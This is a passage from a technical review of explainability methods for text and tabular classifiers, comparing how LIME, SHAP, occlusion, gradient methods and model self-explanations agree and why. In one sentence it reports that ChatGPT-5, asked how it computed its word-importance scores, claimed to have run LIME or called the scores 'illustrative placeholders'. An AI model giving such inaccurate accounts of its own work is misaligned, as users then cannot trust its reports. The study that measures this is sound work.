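Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, which the paper interprets as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. That interpretation is too harsh because rank agreement is a strict measure. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02 on average, so a score just under 0.1 is about four times the chance level.

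The gradient explainers' word rankings were more similar to each other than to those of LIME or Kernel SHAP. The perturbation explainers agreed less closely with each other than the gradient explainers did, even though LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to altered copies of the text. LIME's rank correlations with other explainers were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

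### Newer comparisons with LIME and SHAP

In *PLEX* (2025), Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva propose a faster substitute for LIME and SHAP. They train a small network to predict a word's importance from the embeddings inside a classifier, so explaining a new text doesn't require damaged copies of it. They tested it on a version of BERT (the larger model from which DistilBERT derives) trained to sort tweets into six emotions.

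PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. Their overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose again as more words were included. A 55% overlap for the top two words means they shared 1.1 words on average. The shared top word accounts for about 0.8 of that, so there is little agreement beyond the top word. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP.

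These conditions also favor agreement, because PLEX learned its scores from LIME and SHAP. Its agreement with them therefore isn't independent evidence that the shared words are important. The result is more useful as a warning about small differences in rank, because even an explainer trained to copy another one often picks a different second word.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) found a similar contrast between the top of the ranking and the wider set, using a credit-default model built on tabular data with 17 features. The study ranked the features by average importance across 100 loan applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two explainers shared eight of their top ten features, which random rankings would do about 5% of the time. They shared only one of their top three, and random rankings would share at least one 46% of the time. LIME's top feature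 ranked eleventh under SHAP.

The order of the eight shared features had a τ of 0.43 (p = 0.18), which is weak evidence either way. With eight items, τ must reach 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed fairly strong agreement about order. Pratama and Tseng conclude that SHAP and LIME agree on which features belong in the set but not on their order.

### Models that explain themselves

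A user can also ask a generative language model which words led to its answer. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation, and they can compare it with other explainers' results if the model scores each word. Gradients are often unavailable for these models because companies that offer a model only as an online service don't expose its internal calculations.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had the ChatGPT of the time label 100 film-review sentences, state its confidence and score every word from −1 to 1. They compared those scores with scores from occlusion and LIME, using Krishna and colleagues' measures, and found high disagreement between every pair of methods.

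The three explainers nevertheless did about equally well on erasure tests, which remove or isolate the highlighted words and measure the change in the model's output. When ChatGPT explained before it predicted, removing the words its self-explanation ranked highly lowered its confidence by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.17 for LIME and 0.15 for occlusion. So the low agreement did not show which explainer was worst. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all three explainers were mediocre.

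Much of the disagreement could come from rounding. ChatGPT stated its confidence in round numbers such as 0.8, and these often stayed the same when a word was removed. Occlusion therefore gave a score of exactly zero to 82.6% of words when the explanation came first, and to 54.5% when the prediction came first. The sentences averaged 18 words, so in the first case only about three words per sentence had a nonzero score. A larger top-k set has to include words tied at zero, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

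The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but studies of later models also find unstable self-explanations. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B on deciding whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same thing. Each model explained its decisions under three prompts: a plain request, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

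For Claude and Llama, τ between explanations from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. These figures may understate how consistently each model explains a single decision because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a new prompt in effect creates a new model, which may rely on different evidence.

A comparison within a single prompt avoids that problem, but it gave worse results. Teofili and colleagues also asked each model to edit the records so that its decision would flip. For single words, on average at most 5% of the words a model changed were among those it had ranked highest. When the team asked ChatGPT-5 how it had computed its scores, its answers usually described running LIME, but in several cases they described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

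Unlike Huang and colleagues, this team found a clear difference in faithfulness. They removed the top-ranked features step by step and measured how well the model still matched records; a lower score means a more faithful explanation. Two perturbation explainers designed for record matching scored below 0.1, and self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. The results probably differ partly because the newer test used the models' decisions instead of their rounded confidence. The test also removes features much as a perturbation explainer does, which probably favours those two methods.

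Even a model's own choice of top features can be unreliable. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rank all the features behind its recommendations, then altered each one to test how necessary it was. In 55% of the 40 responses, a feature ranked below third was more necessary than at least one of the top three. This was a small exploratory test, but it suggests that comparing only the top three would often miss something that mattered.

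The prompt also has a large effect when a language model explains a different model's decisions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) asked GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the top four features behind credit-risk predictions and compared their answers with the features ranked highest by SHAP or the predictor's coefficients. Average overlap was about 0.05 to 0.25 without worked examples in the prompt, and 0.30 to 0.53 with them.

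### Comparing figures across studies

These results should not be compared directly to claim that explainers agree more in one setting than another, because the same value can describe different measurements. For example, 0.43 appears twice. For the BiLSTM, it is an average over thousands of rankings of every token in a text. For the credit model, it describes one ranking of eight features that both explainers had already placed in their top ten.

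Correcting feature agreement for chance makes it easier to compare, so the last column gives values corrected with Han and Kim's formula. The chance levels for text are based on the average length.

| Comparison | k | Feature agreement | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient and Gradient × Input, news topics | 11 of 44 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| PLEX and LIME, emotions | 2 of 22 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
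| SHAP and LIME, credit | 10 of 17 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SHAP and LIME, credit | 3 of 17 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The first three raw figures range from 0.55 to 0.80 but are nearly the same after correction. They still describe different kinds of agreement, because the plain gradient and Gradient × Input share most of their computation, PLEX is an imitation of LIME, and the credit figures concern average importance over many applicants instead of a single prediction.

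Other figures are even harder to compare. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studied models that summarise news articles and found a feature agreement of up to 0.75 at k = 11. The AG News experiment used the same k, but the agreement expected by chance also depends on how many units the explainers had to choose from. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues report agreement on the top 20 tokens of medical abstracts as a Jaccard index, which is on a different scale.

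Some of the disagreement between two explainers comes from the set-up if one scores words and the other scores word pieces, or if one explains a probability and the other a raw class score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends first checking that both explain the same model output and score the same units.

### Which patterns recur

Comparisons within a study are safer, since the measure and the data stay the same. The most consistent pattern is lower agreement for more complex models. Agreement fell from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT on all five of Neely and colleagues' datasets, and from averaged word embeddings to a recurrent network in Jain and Wallace's tests on film reviews. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for a neural network compared with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. None of these studies changed complexity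 alone, so they don't establish that it caused the difference. But if low agreement is normal for transformers, a user who flags every explanation with low overlap will flag most explanations of these models.

Explainers that share a computation also tend to agree. On DistilBERT, the only pairs with a τ above 0.3 were Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP (0.39 to 0.55) and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP (0.45 to 0.60). In each pair, the second explainer builds on the first. A shared goal evidently matters much less than a shared computation, since Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both designed to estimate Shapley values but had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18.

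Belonging to the same broad family is a rougher guide to whether two explainers will agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scores a language model's internal features instead of its input tokens, found that two gradient methods correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. On DistilBERT, however, Integrated Gradients agreed better with LIME than with DeepLIFT on three of the five datasets. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input agreed well on AG News but disagreed strongly on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset Krishna and colleagues used.

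Self-explanations seem to differ from all these families in the kind of token they select. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) studied four openly available language models. Standard explainers tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens, while the self-explanations selected subsets of words that did well in faithfulness tests. Low overlap between the two may therefore reflect the kinds of token each method usually selects more than anything specific to one prediction.

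The evidence that explainers disagree more on longer inputs is weaker. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on tables and suggested that it grows with the number of features. But the agreement expected by chance on their top-k measures is also lower for text (0.25 for AG News) than for tables (0.71 for COMPAS). Kendall's τ, which has a chance level of zero at any length, is almost the same for IMDb's full reviews as for SST-2's single sentences on both models.

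## Why can sound explainers disagree?

Two explainers can both compute exactly what their designers intended and still put different tokens at the top, so low overlap does not always mean that an explainer has failed. Often they define importance differently. Explainers can also pick different words from the same phrase, vary from one run to the next, or rank one token above another when both affect the model's output equally.

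### Different definitions of importance

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb" (or both), plus 0.05 if it contains "brief". A review with all three words gets 1.05.

When occlusion hides "great", the review still contains "superb", so the output stays at 1.05 and "great" scores 0. "Superb" scores 0 for the same reason. Hiding "brief" lowers the output to 1.00, so "brief" scores 0.05 and ranks first.

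For the Shapley value, "great" is added before "superb" in half of the possible orders and raises the output by 1. In the other half it adds nothing, so its score is 0.5. "Superb" also scores 0.5, while "brief" scores 0.05 and ranks last.

Both results are correct. Removing "great" alone changes nothing, and the two words of praise account for nearly all of the review's score. Yet the two explainers have no overlap at k = 1.

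Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give a general account of such cases using functional decomposition, which splits a model into a sum of effects of single features and of groups. For this classifier, let g, s and b equal 1 if "great", "superb" and "brief" are present and 0 if not. Then

$$f = g + s - gs + 0.05\,b$$

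The term −gs is an interaction that stops the second word of praise from adding anything. Explainers differ in how much of it they assign to each word. A pure effect measures what a word contributes when no other word is present, so it leaves the interaction out. A full effect, such as occlusion, assigns the whole interaction to each of the two words. The Shapley value, a partial effect, divides each interaction equally among the words involved.

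| Score | "great" | "superb" | "brief" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect (word on its own) | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Partial effect (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Full effect (occlusion) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Explainers can also disagree because they score interactions between words differently. If a model outputs 1 only when "not" and "bad" both appear, each word has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of 0.5 and an occlusion score of 1.

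Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar conflict in a sentiment model trained on IMDB reviews, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On its own, "but" made the output more negative. Its Shapley value and full effect were positive, because it interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Two explainers could therefore highlight "but" with opposite signs and both be correct.

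*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2024) uses the same idea to compare three measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Partial dependence captures a pure effect by fixing one feature and averaging the prediction over the others. Permutation importance captures a full effect by replacing one feature with random values and measuring how much the output changes. SHAP falls between the two.

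Their toy model has features drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. It outputs x₀ if x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise, so x₁ only determines which of the other two features the model uses. By their definitions, the importance of x₁ is 0 for partial dependence, 0.04 for SHAP and 0.17 for permutation importance, where x₁ ties for most important feature. But if the data are split near x₁ = 0, the model copies one feature in each half, and the three measures agree.

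Laberge and colleagues prove that these three methods agree whenever a model has no interactions, so if they disagree, the model has some. They conclude that the methods are trustworthy only when they agree. This is a decent argument for something like the overlap check, since disagreement would show the user that one list of scores can't sum up the model. But even when the methods disagree, each method's scores are still correct by its own definition. Matching top-k sets also don't prove that interactions are absent. In the "great" and "superb" example, pure effects and Shapley values rank the words identically despite a strong interaction.

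### Different neighbourhoods

The proof also doesn't cover gradient explainers, which can disagree with others even about a linear model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that the plain gradient recovers a linear model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients recover each weight times the input value. If two features have weights 2 and 0.5 and values 0.1 and 3, the gradient ranks the first higher (2 against 0.5), while the other explainers rank the second higher (1.5 against 0.2).

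Curvature has a similar effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. If a second feature contributes 0.1 at a constant rate over the same range, the plain gradient will rank that feature first, while Integrated Gradients will rank it second.

Han and colleagues show that eight common explainers, including all of these, each fit a linear model to the classifier in some neighbourhood of the input and use the coefficients as scores. The plain gradient uses a neighbourhood of tiny changes to the input, Integrated Gradients uses copies of the whole input scaled down towards zero, and occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP use copies with features missing. The explainers also differ in whether the linear model must match the classifier's outputs or its gradients.

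The size of the neighbourhood alone can change the ranking. For example, suppose a simplified LIME keeps each word of the review with probability p and weights all copies equally. A copy that contains "great" always scores 1 for praise, and a copy without it scores 1 only if it contains "superb", which happens with probability p. The coefficient for "great" is therefore 1 − p. At p = 0.5 it is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. At p = 0.9 it is 0.1, and when p is above 0.95, "brief" ranks first, as it does under occlusion.

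The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. So no explainer can be best everywhere unless the model itself is linear. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular explainer is accurate even in its own neighbourhood. For example, the best linear fit for the simplified LIME at p = 0.5 differs from the true output by 0.25 on every copy of the review.

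Han and colleagues compared explainers on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, and the ranking depended on the test. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the test replaced features with zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when the test added small amounts of noise instead.

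They recommend gradient-based explainers for continuous values and removal-based explainers for features that are either present or absent. Text fits neither type well, because a token could be replaced by any of thousands of others. By their criterion, none of the eight explainers suits discrete inputs of that kind, so it may be generous to call them all sound when they explain text.

### What stands in for a missing word

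Any explainer that removes words must replace them with something. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of replacement as a cause of disagreement separate from interactions. An explainer can use a fixed baseline, such as a placeholder. It can also draw values from other examples without regard to the features that remain (marginal masking), or draw values that fit those features (conditional masking). Marginal and conditional masking give different results only if features depend on each other, as words in a text nearly always do.

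Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains "Kong", and the text contains "Hong Kong". If a placeholder replaces removed words, the Shapley value of "Kong" is 1 and that of "Hong" is 0. If a language model fills the gaps instead, it can restore "Kong" from "Hong", so each word gets about 0.5. Occlusion with the same gap-filling gives both words about 0, because the language model can restore either word from the other.

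Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four strongly correlated features, one of which the model didn't use. Under conditional masking, the unused feature had as large a pure effect as the others. This result is reasonable as a description of which features carry information about the output, but misleading as a description of what the model computes. A user who cares about faithfulness therefore has reason to prefer a placeholder or marginal masking.

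These also have a drawback, because they produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, explain one prediction of diabetes with four explainers. The plain gradient ranks family history first, while SHAP ranks glucose first. Body mass index counts against the diagnosis under SHAP and in favour of it under LIME and Integrated Gradients. Rawal and colleagues attribute such variation to the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs near the real one, and argue that a good explanation shouldn't depend on it. If they are right, some of these disagreements don't come only from the explainers' different definitions, because the scores partly describe how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

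The best evidence that interactions and dependence cause disagreement in practice comes from Herbinger and colleagues' experiments on bicycle rentals. They divided the data into regions, for example by working day and hour, and measured the remaining disagreement on held-out data. After three levels of splitting, disagreement between full and pure effects fell to 3–4% of its original size for all three types of model, and disagreement between marginal and conditional masking fell to 11–16%. Some reduction was expected because the algorithm chooses regions to reduce this disagreement, but the size of the reduction suggests that interactions and dependence account for most of the conflict between the measures compared. The data had only ten features, and splitting texts into comparable regions would be much harder.

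Disagreement between explainers can reflect the model as well as the explainers' settings. For a model without interactions, occlusion and Shapley values with the same placeholder would agree. They differ in the review example because the classifier treats "great" and "superb" as substitutes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore overstates its conclusion that disagreement between explainers with different settings "reflects the choices, not the model".

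Explainers may also disagree because their explanations are wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so explainers are more likely to produce "differently false explanations" of them. Agreement does tend to be lower on complex models, but this doesn't show whether the explanations are false, because such models probably also contain more interactions, which would make sound explainers disagree more too.

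### Different words from the same phrase

In their 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues compared the top four tokens from six explainers to see which kinds of word each one selects. They used e-SNLI, the set of sentence pairs with human highlights that they had also used in 2023.

The explainers fell into two groups. Partition SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient selected similar kinds of words to the human annotators. Gradient × Input and two versions of Integrated Gradients selected a different mix, in which punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens. Kamp and colleagues compared the groups on stop words (common words such as "the"), punctuation and parts of speech. They found significant differences in 25 of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups, and none within either group.

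They doubt that the model really relied on punctuation, since nearly every example consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop. They suggest that some explainers may roughly locate the important part of a sentence without identifying the exact token. A simpler possible explanation is chance, since two full stops make up about 8% of an average 24-token text, and an explainer that picked tokens at random would select nearly as much punctuation.

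The study's clearest example involves determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 of these phrases that Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient and Gradient × Input had all highlighted at least in part. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, Gradient × Input selected the determiner. Both explainers usually selected only one of the two tokens, so they often selected different tokens from the same phrase.

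Kamp and colleagues describe this as a systematic difference in preference. The plain gradient clearly favours nouns, but the result for Gradient × Input is close to what choosing between the two tokens at random would produce. Kamp and colleagues also speculate that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which often did no better than shuffled scores, are among the less faithful explainers. Low overlap of this kind may therefore be a justified warning about one explainer, and comparing by phrase would hide that warning. A follow-up, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), examines six explainers for built-in preferences for certain words and positions.

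### Different runs of the same explainer

Random sampling can also make two runs of LIME, or two runs of SHAP, disagree about the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset, in which a model confidently rejects an applicant. One run of SHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run, on the same model and applicant, gave a completely different top three: savings, checking account and credit history.

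Such complete reversals are not typical, but even the top feature can change from run to run. On a larger credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues explained each of a transformer's predictions five times, and the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On the German credit data and a diabetes dataset, the most common top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

Small errors are enough to cause disagreement when scores are close. Suppose two tokens have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. One run will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two runs will order them differently 36% of the time. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard deviation and lowers the rate of disagreement between runs to about 14%.

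Stable output doesn't guarantee that the explainer still measures the same thing. SHAP draws replacement values from background data, and Hwang and colleagues also tested a version that summarises this data as a small number of cluster centres. This version varied much less between runs, but changing the background also changed the definition of a missing feature. On the larger credit dataset, its top three features differed substantially from those of SHAP with the full background data in 78–90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

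These results all come from tabular data. On text, an explainer that replaces hidden tokens with a fixed placeholder has no background data to sample, so only its choice of which tokens to hide in each copy varies. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients don't sample at all.

### Several faithful rankings

Even perfect scores may not determine a single ranking. Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, and that many rankings may be equally faithful. They ask which of two words matters more if together they indicate a contradiction. Suppose one sentence describes a man as "asleep", another describes him as "running", and the model predicts a contradiction only if both words are present. The words then have equal Shapley values and equal occlusion scores. If two explainers each select only the top word (k = 1) and break the tie at random, they will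 choose different words half the time.

Comparing top-k sets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it when the tie falls at the cut-off. The argument also shows only that faithful rankings can conflict. Neely and colleagues didn't establish that the conflicting rankings in their own experiments were all faithful, and some may well have been poor.

Kamp and colleagues write that if one explainer disagrees with the majority, then that explainer, the majority or all of them must be unfaithful. This common line of reasoning leaves out the case in which all of them are faithful, as occlusion and Shapley values are in the review example.

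### Telling the causes apart

Random variation is the easiest cause to test, so it makes sense to start there. The user can run each sampling explainer about five times and measure how much its top-k sets overlap. If LIME shares only half of its top tokens with its own reruns, there is little point in asking why it shares only half with occlusion. Repeated runs are practical for single predictions, because the slowest set-up that Hwang and colleagues describe took about 24 hours for 9,000 predictions, or roughly ten seconds each. If the scores on either side of the cut-off are still nearly equal after averaging the runs, the tokens are effectively tied, and a different k may remove the disagreement.

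The explainers should next share settings as far as possible. They should all explain the same output, and the perturbation explainers should use the same placeholder for missing words. Integrated Gradients can use that placeholder's embedding as its baseline. If overlap rises, the disagreement came at least partly from how the explainers treated missing words. Comparing by phrase, with a correction for chance, will then show whether they at least highlight the same part of the text.

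To test for interactions, the user can remove the disputed tokens one at a time and then in pairs. For tokens i and j, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{-i}) - f(x_{-j}) + f(x_{-ij})$$

where the subscripts show which tokens are missing. It is zero if the two tokens contribute independently. For "great" and "superb" it is 1.05 − 1.05 − 1.05 + 0.05 = −1, and a negative value for two tokens that support the prediction means that each can stand in for the other. For "asleep" and "running" it is +1, because neither word works alone. With four disputed tokens, the test takes only 11 runs of the model.

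Testing tokens in pairs can miss larger groups of substitutes. If the review also contained "excellent", and the classifier accepted any one of the three positive words, removing any two would leave the output unchanged and every pairwise interaction would be zero. It therefore also helps to remove all the disputed tokens at once. If that changes the output far more than the sum of the changes from removing each token alone, the tokens are substitutes for one another, and their low occlusion scores don't conflict with high Shapley values.

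## Why can explainers agree and all be wrong about the model?

Several explainers can pick the same token because it mattered to the prediction or because they all make the same mistake, and the overlap alone doesn't show which. The earlier film-review calculation, in which a second explainer raised the probability of a true driver from 67% to 90%, relied on the explainers' errors being independent. Explainers often share formulas, altered texts, baselines or a bias towards certain kinds of token, any of which makes a shared token weaker evidence.

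### What a shared token is worth

Suppose that 4 of a text's 25 tokens drove the prediction. Each explainer selects an important token with probability 0.6 and an unimportant one with probability 0.1, so it selects 4 × 0.6 + 21 × 0.1 = 4.5 tokens on average. Before anyone runs an explainer, a given token has a 4/25 = 16% chance of mattering. Once one explainer selects it, the probability is

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.6}{0.16 \times 0.6 + 0.84 \times 0.1} \approx 0.53$$

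If a second explainer errs independently and selects the same token, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.6^2}{0.16 \times 0.6^2 + 0.84 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.87$$

Now suppose the second explainer copies the first one's choice half the time and chooses independently otherwise. When the first explainer has selected a token, the second selects it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if the token matters, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it doesn't. The probability that a shared token matters is then only

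$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.80}{0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.84 \times 0.1 \times 0.55} \approx 0.62$$

An explainer that always copies adds nothing, so the probability stays at 53%.

| How often the second explainer copies | Average number of shared tokens | Probability that a shared token matters |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.7 | 87% |
| 10% of the time | 1.9 | 79% |
| 25% of the time | 2.4 | 71% |
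| 50% of the time | 3.1 | 62% |
| Always | 4.5 | 53% |

Copying between explainers raises their overlap but makes each token they share less trustworthy. So if two pairs of explainers are equally accurate, the pair with the higher overlap gives weaker evidence for each token it shares. Yet people who use overlap as a reliability check take a higher score as stronger evidence.

A user can't tell from the overlap alone how many of the shared tokens are important. Two explainers that share 3.1 tokens on average might be the half-copying pair, in which case 62% of the shared tokens are important. They might also be independent explainers that each find 87% of the important tokens, in which case 98% of the shared tokens are important.

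Explainers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose every explainer is as likely to select three of the 21 unimportant tokens, perhaps a comma and two full stops, as it is to select the important ones. Each explainer selects these three with probability 0.6 and the other 18 unimportant tokens with probability 1/60, so its average error rate is still 0.1. A token that two explainers share now matters with probability 57%. Adding more explainers doesn't help because they are all equally likely to select any of the same seven tokens, and only four of those are important, so the probability can't rise above 4/7.

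Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that validating one explainer with another may pass on shared biases. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites this warning and lists seven papers that treat high agreement as a sign that explainers are converging on a reliable explanation.

### Shared formulas

Some explainers agree because they compute nearly the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Gradient × Input as Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline and a single step along the path. Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. Occlusion computes one of the terms that a Shapley value averages, the one in which every other token is present. These links help explain why the most closely correlated pairs of explainers on DistilBERT were those in which one builds on the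 other.

Related explainers also share weaknesses. In the earlier example of 1 − e^(−5x), the plain gradient ranked one feature above another that had contributed ten times as much, because the curve had flattened out. Gradient × Input gives the same scores, and so the same wrong ranking, because both inputs equal 1 and multiplying by them changes nothing.

In a linear model, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input agree exactly if they use the same baseline. Each multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, so their correlation is 1 whatever the data.

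*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared such agreement with measured effects. The study trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from internal features of GPT-2 Small, and scored the features with the three explainers. It then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. With a linear classifier, the explainers' shared scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of these effects and −0.05 with their direction.

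With a small neural network as the classifier, the explainers could disagree, and their rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of those effects were indistinguishable from zero. The explainers may still have been right about the small classifier, because that was the model they explained, while the study measured effects on GPT-2. But a user who took their agreement as evidence about GPT-2 would have been misled. All three explainers also relied on signals passed backwards through the network, since the version of SHAP tested was Deep-SHAP.

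### Shared inputs and baselines

LIME, SHAP and occlusion also share a weakness, because they all rely on the model's response to unnatural texts with words missing. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient had a long hospital stay. They then wrote a realistic medical note and had LIME make 500 copies with words removed. The model gave 86 of the copies, including some close to nonsense, a probability above 0.75 for a long stay.

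Part of that confidence may be reasonable. One copy that scored 0.778 had lost most of its grammar but still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease and pain. The demonstration also covers only one invented note and one explainer. Still, every perturbation explainer builds its scores from outputs like these, so if a model reacts strangely to missing words, the same reaction will affect all of their scores.

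Suppose the film-review classifier adds 0.3 to a review's score for "superb" and subtracts 0.5 if the text begins with a placeholder. No real review begins with one, so the second rule never affects a real prediction. But replacing the first word, "The", with the placeholder triggers it. If occlusion, LIME and SHAP all hide words this way, they will all give "The" a score of 0.5 and "superb" 0.3. All three will therefore rank "The" first, although it has no effect on the score of any real review. An attacker can also mislead LIME and SHAP, as *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

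Integrated Gradients belongs to a different family, but it makes the same mistake if its baseline is the placeholder's embedding, because completeness requires its scores to account for the 0.5 as well. Giving explainers the same settings makes disagreement easier to interpret, but it also makes agreement less informative, because any error from those settings will affect every explainer.

A shared baseline can also hide a token. Suppose a rare word isn't in a model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer replaces it with an "unknown" token. If the user also chooses that token as the placeholder, occlusion replaces it with itself and records no change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also give it zero, because the input matches the baseline at that position. All three methods therefore rate the word as unimportant, even if the model relied on it. Newer language models split rare words into pieces and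 seldom need an unknown token, but any other token that matches the baseline gets zero in the same way.

More often the baseline changes the scores without setting them to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work in which switching Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline to an average baseline could change the sign of most features' scores, for the same model and input. Two explainers that both use the all-zero baseline might therefore agree only because they share it.

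### Shared preferences for certain tokens

Explainers can also favour the same kinds of word or the same places in a text. Kamp and colleagues found that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both often select punctuation, so their agreement on a full stop is weak evidence that it affected a particular prediction.

Miok and colleagues found a similar problem in LIME's top ten tokens for 20 discharge summaries. The tokens that appeared most often included underscores, numbers and function words such as "and" and "no". Some of these may have been informative, since "no" can reverse the meaning of a medical finding. But when the team deleted the top tokens one by one, the model's confidence usually fell sharply for the first one or two and hardly changed after the first three or four. More than half of LIME's top ten could therefore have had little effect on the prediction. A second explainer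 that favours frequent tokens could match many of those without identifying anything the model used.

The model may contribute to these preferences. *Explanation Bias is a Product* found that the models whose explanations were most biased towards particular words were the least biased towards particular positions, and vice versa. If the bias partly depends on the model, different explainers could show the same bias when applied to the same model.

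### Do the top tokens depend on the model at all?

One way to detect a shared error is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and comparing the new explanations with the originals. If an explainer produces the same explanation for the trained and randomized networks, that explanation can't reflect what the network learned.

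The plain gradient changed substantially, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on their way through the network, hardly changed. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without using a trained model. Two methods can therefore agree on what to highlight even if one of them has no access to the classifier.

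The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signed scores, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but with absolute scores the rankings stayed similar for much longer. Both explainers multiply a gradient by the input (or by its distance from a baseline), so large input values tend to get large scores even if the gradient is random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* records both as passing the test, which is fair only if the user keeps the signs, and the overlap check usually drops them.

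The same arithmetic applies to text. If a gradient is random, Gradient × Input will tend to give higher absolute scores to tokens whose embeddings have larger norms. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline will tend to favour the same tokens, so the two methods' top tokens could overlap well even on a network that has learned nothing.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used all 16 combinations of four pretrained language models and four datasets. Each classifier had a pretrained language model, called the encoder, and a few extra layers that turn its output into a class. For each combination, the team trained one classifier and compared it with two others. The first was trained the same way, but from different random starting values in the extra layers, and it gave the same prediction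 as the original on 88% to 98% of texts. The second kept the original classifier's encoder but had random, untrained extra layers.

They then used the Jaccard index to measure how much one explainer's top 25% of tokens overlapped between classifiers. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.14.

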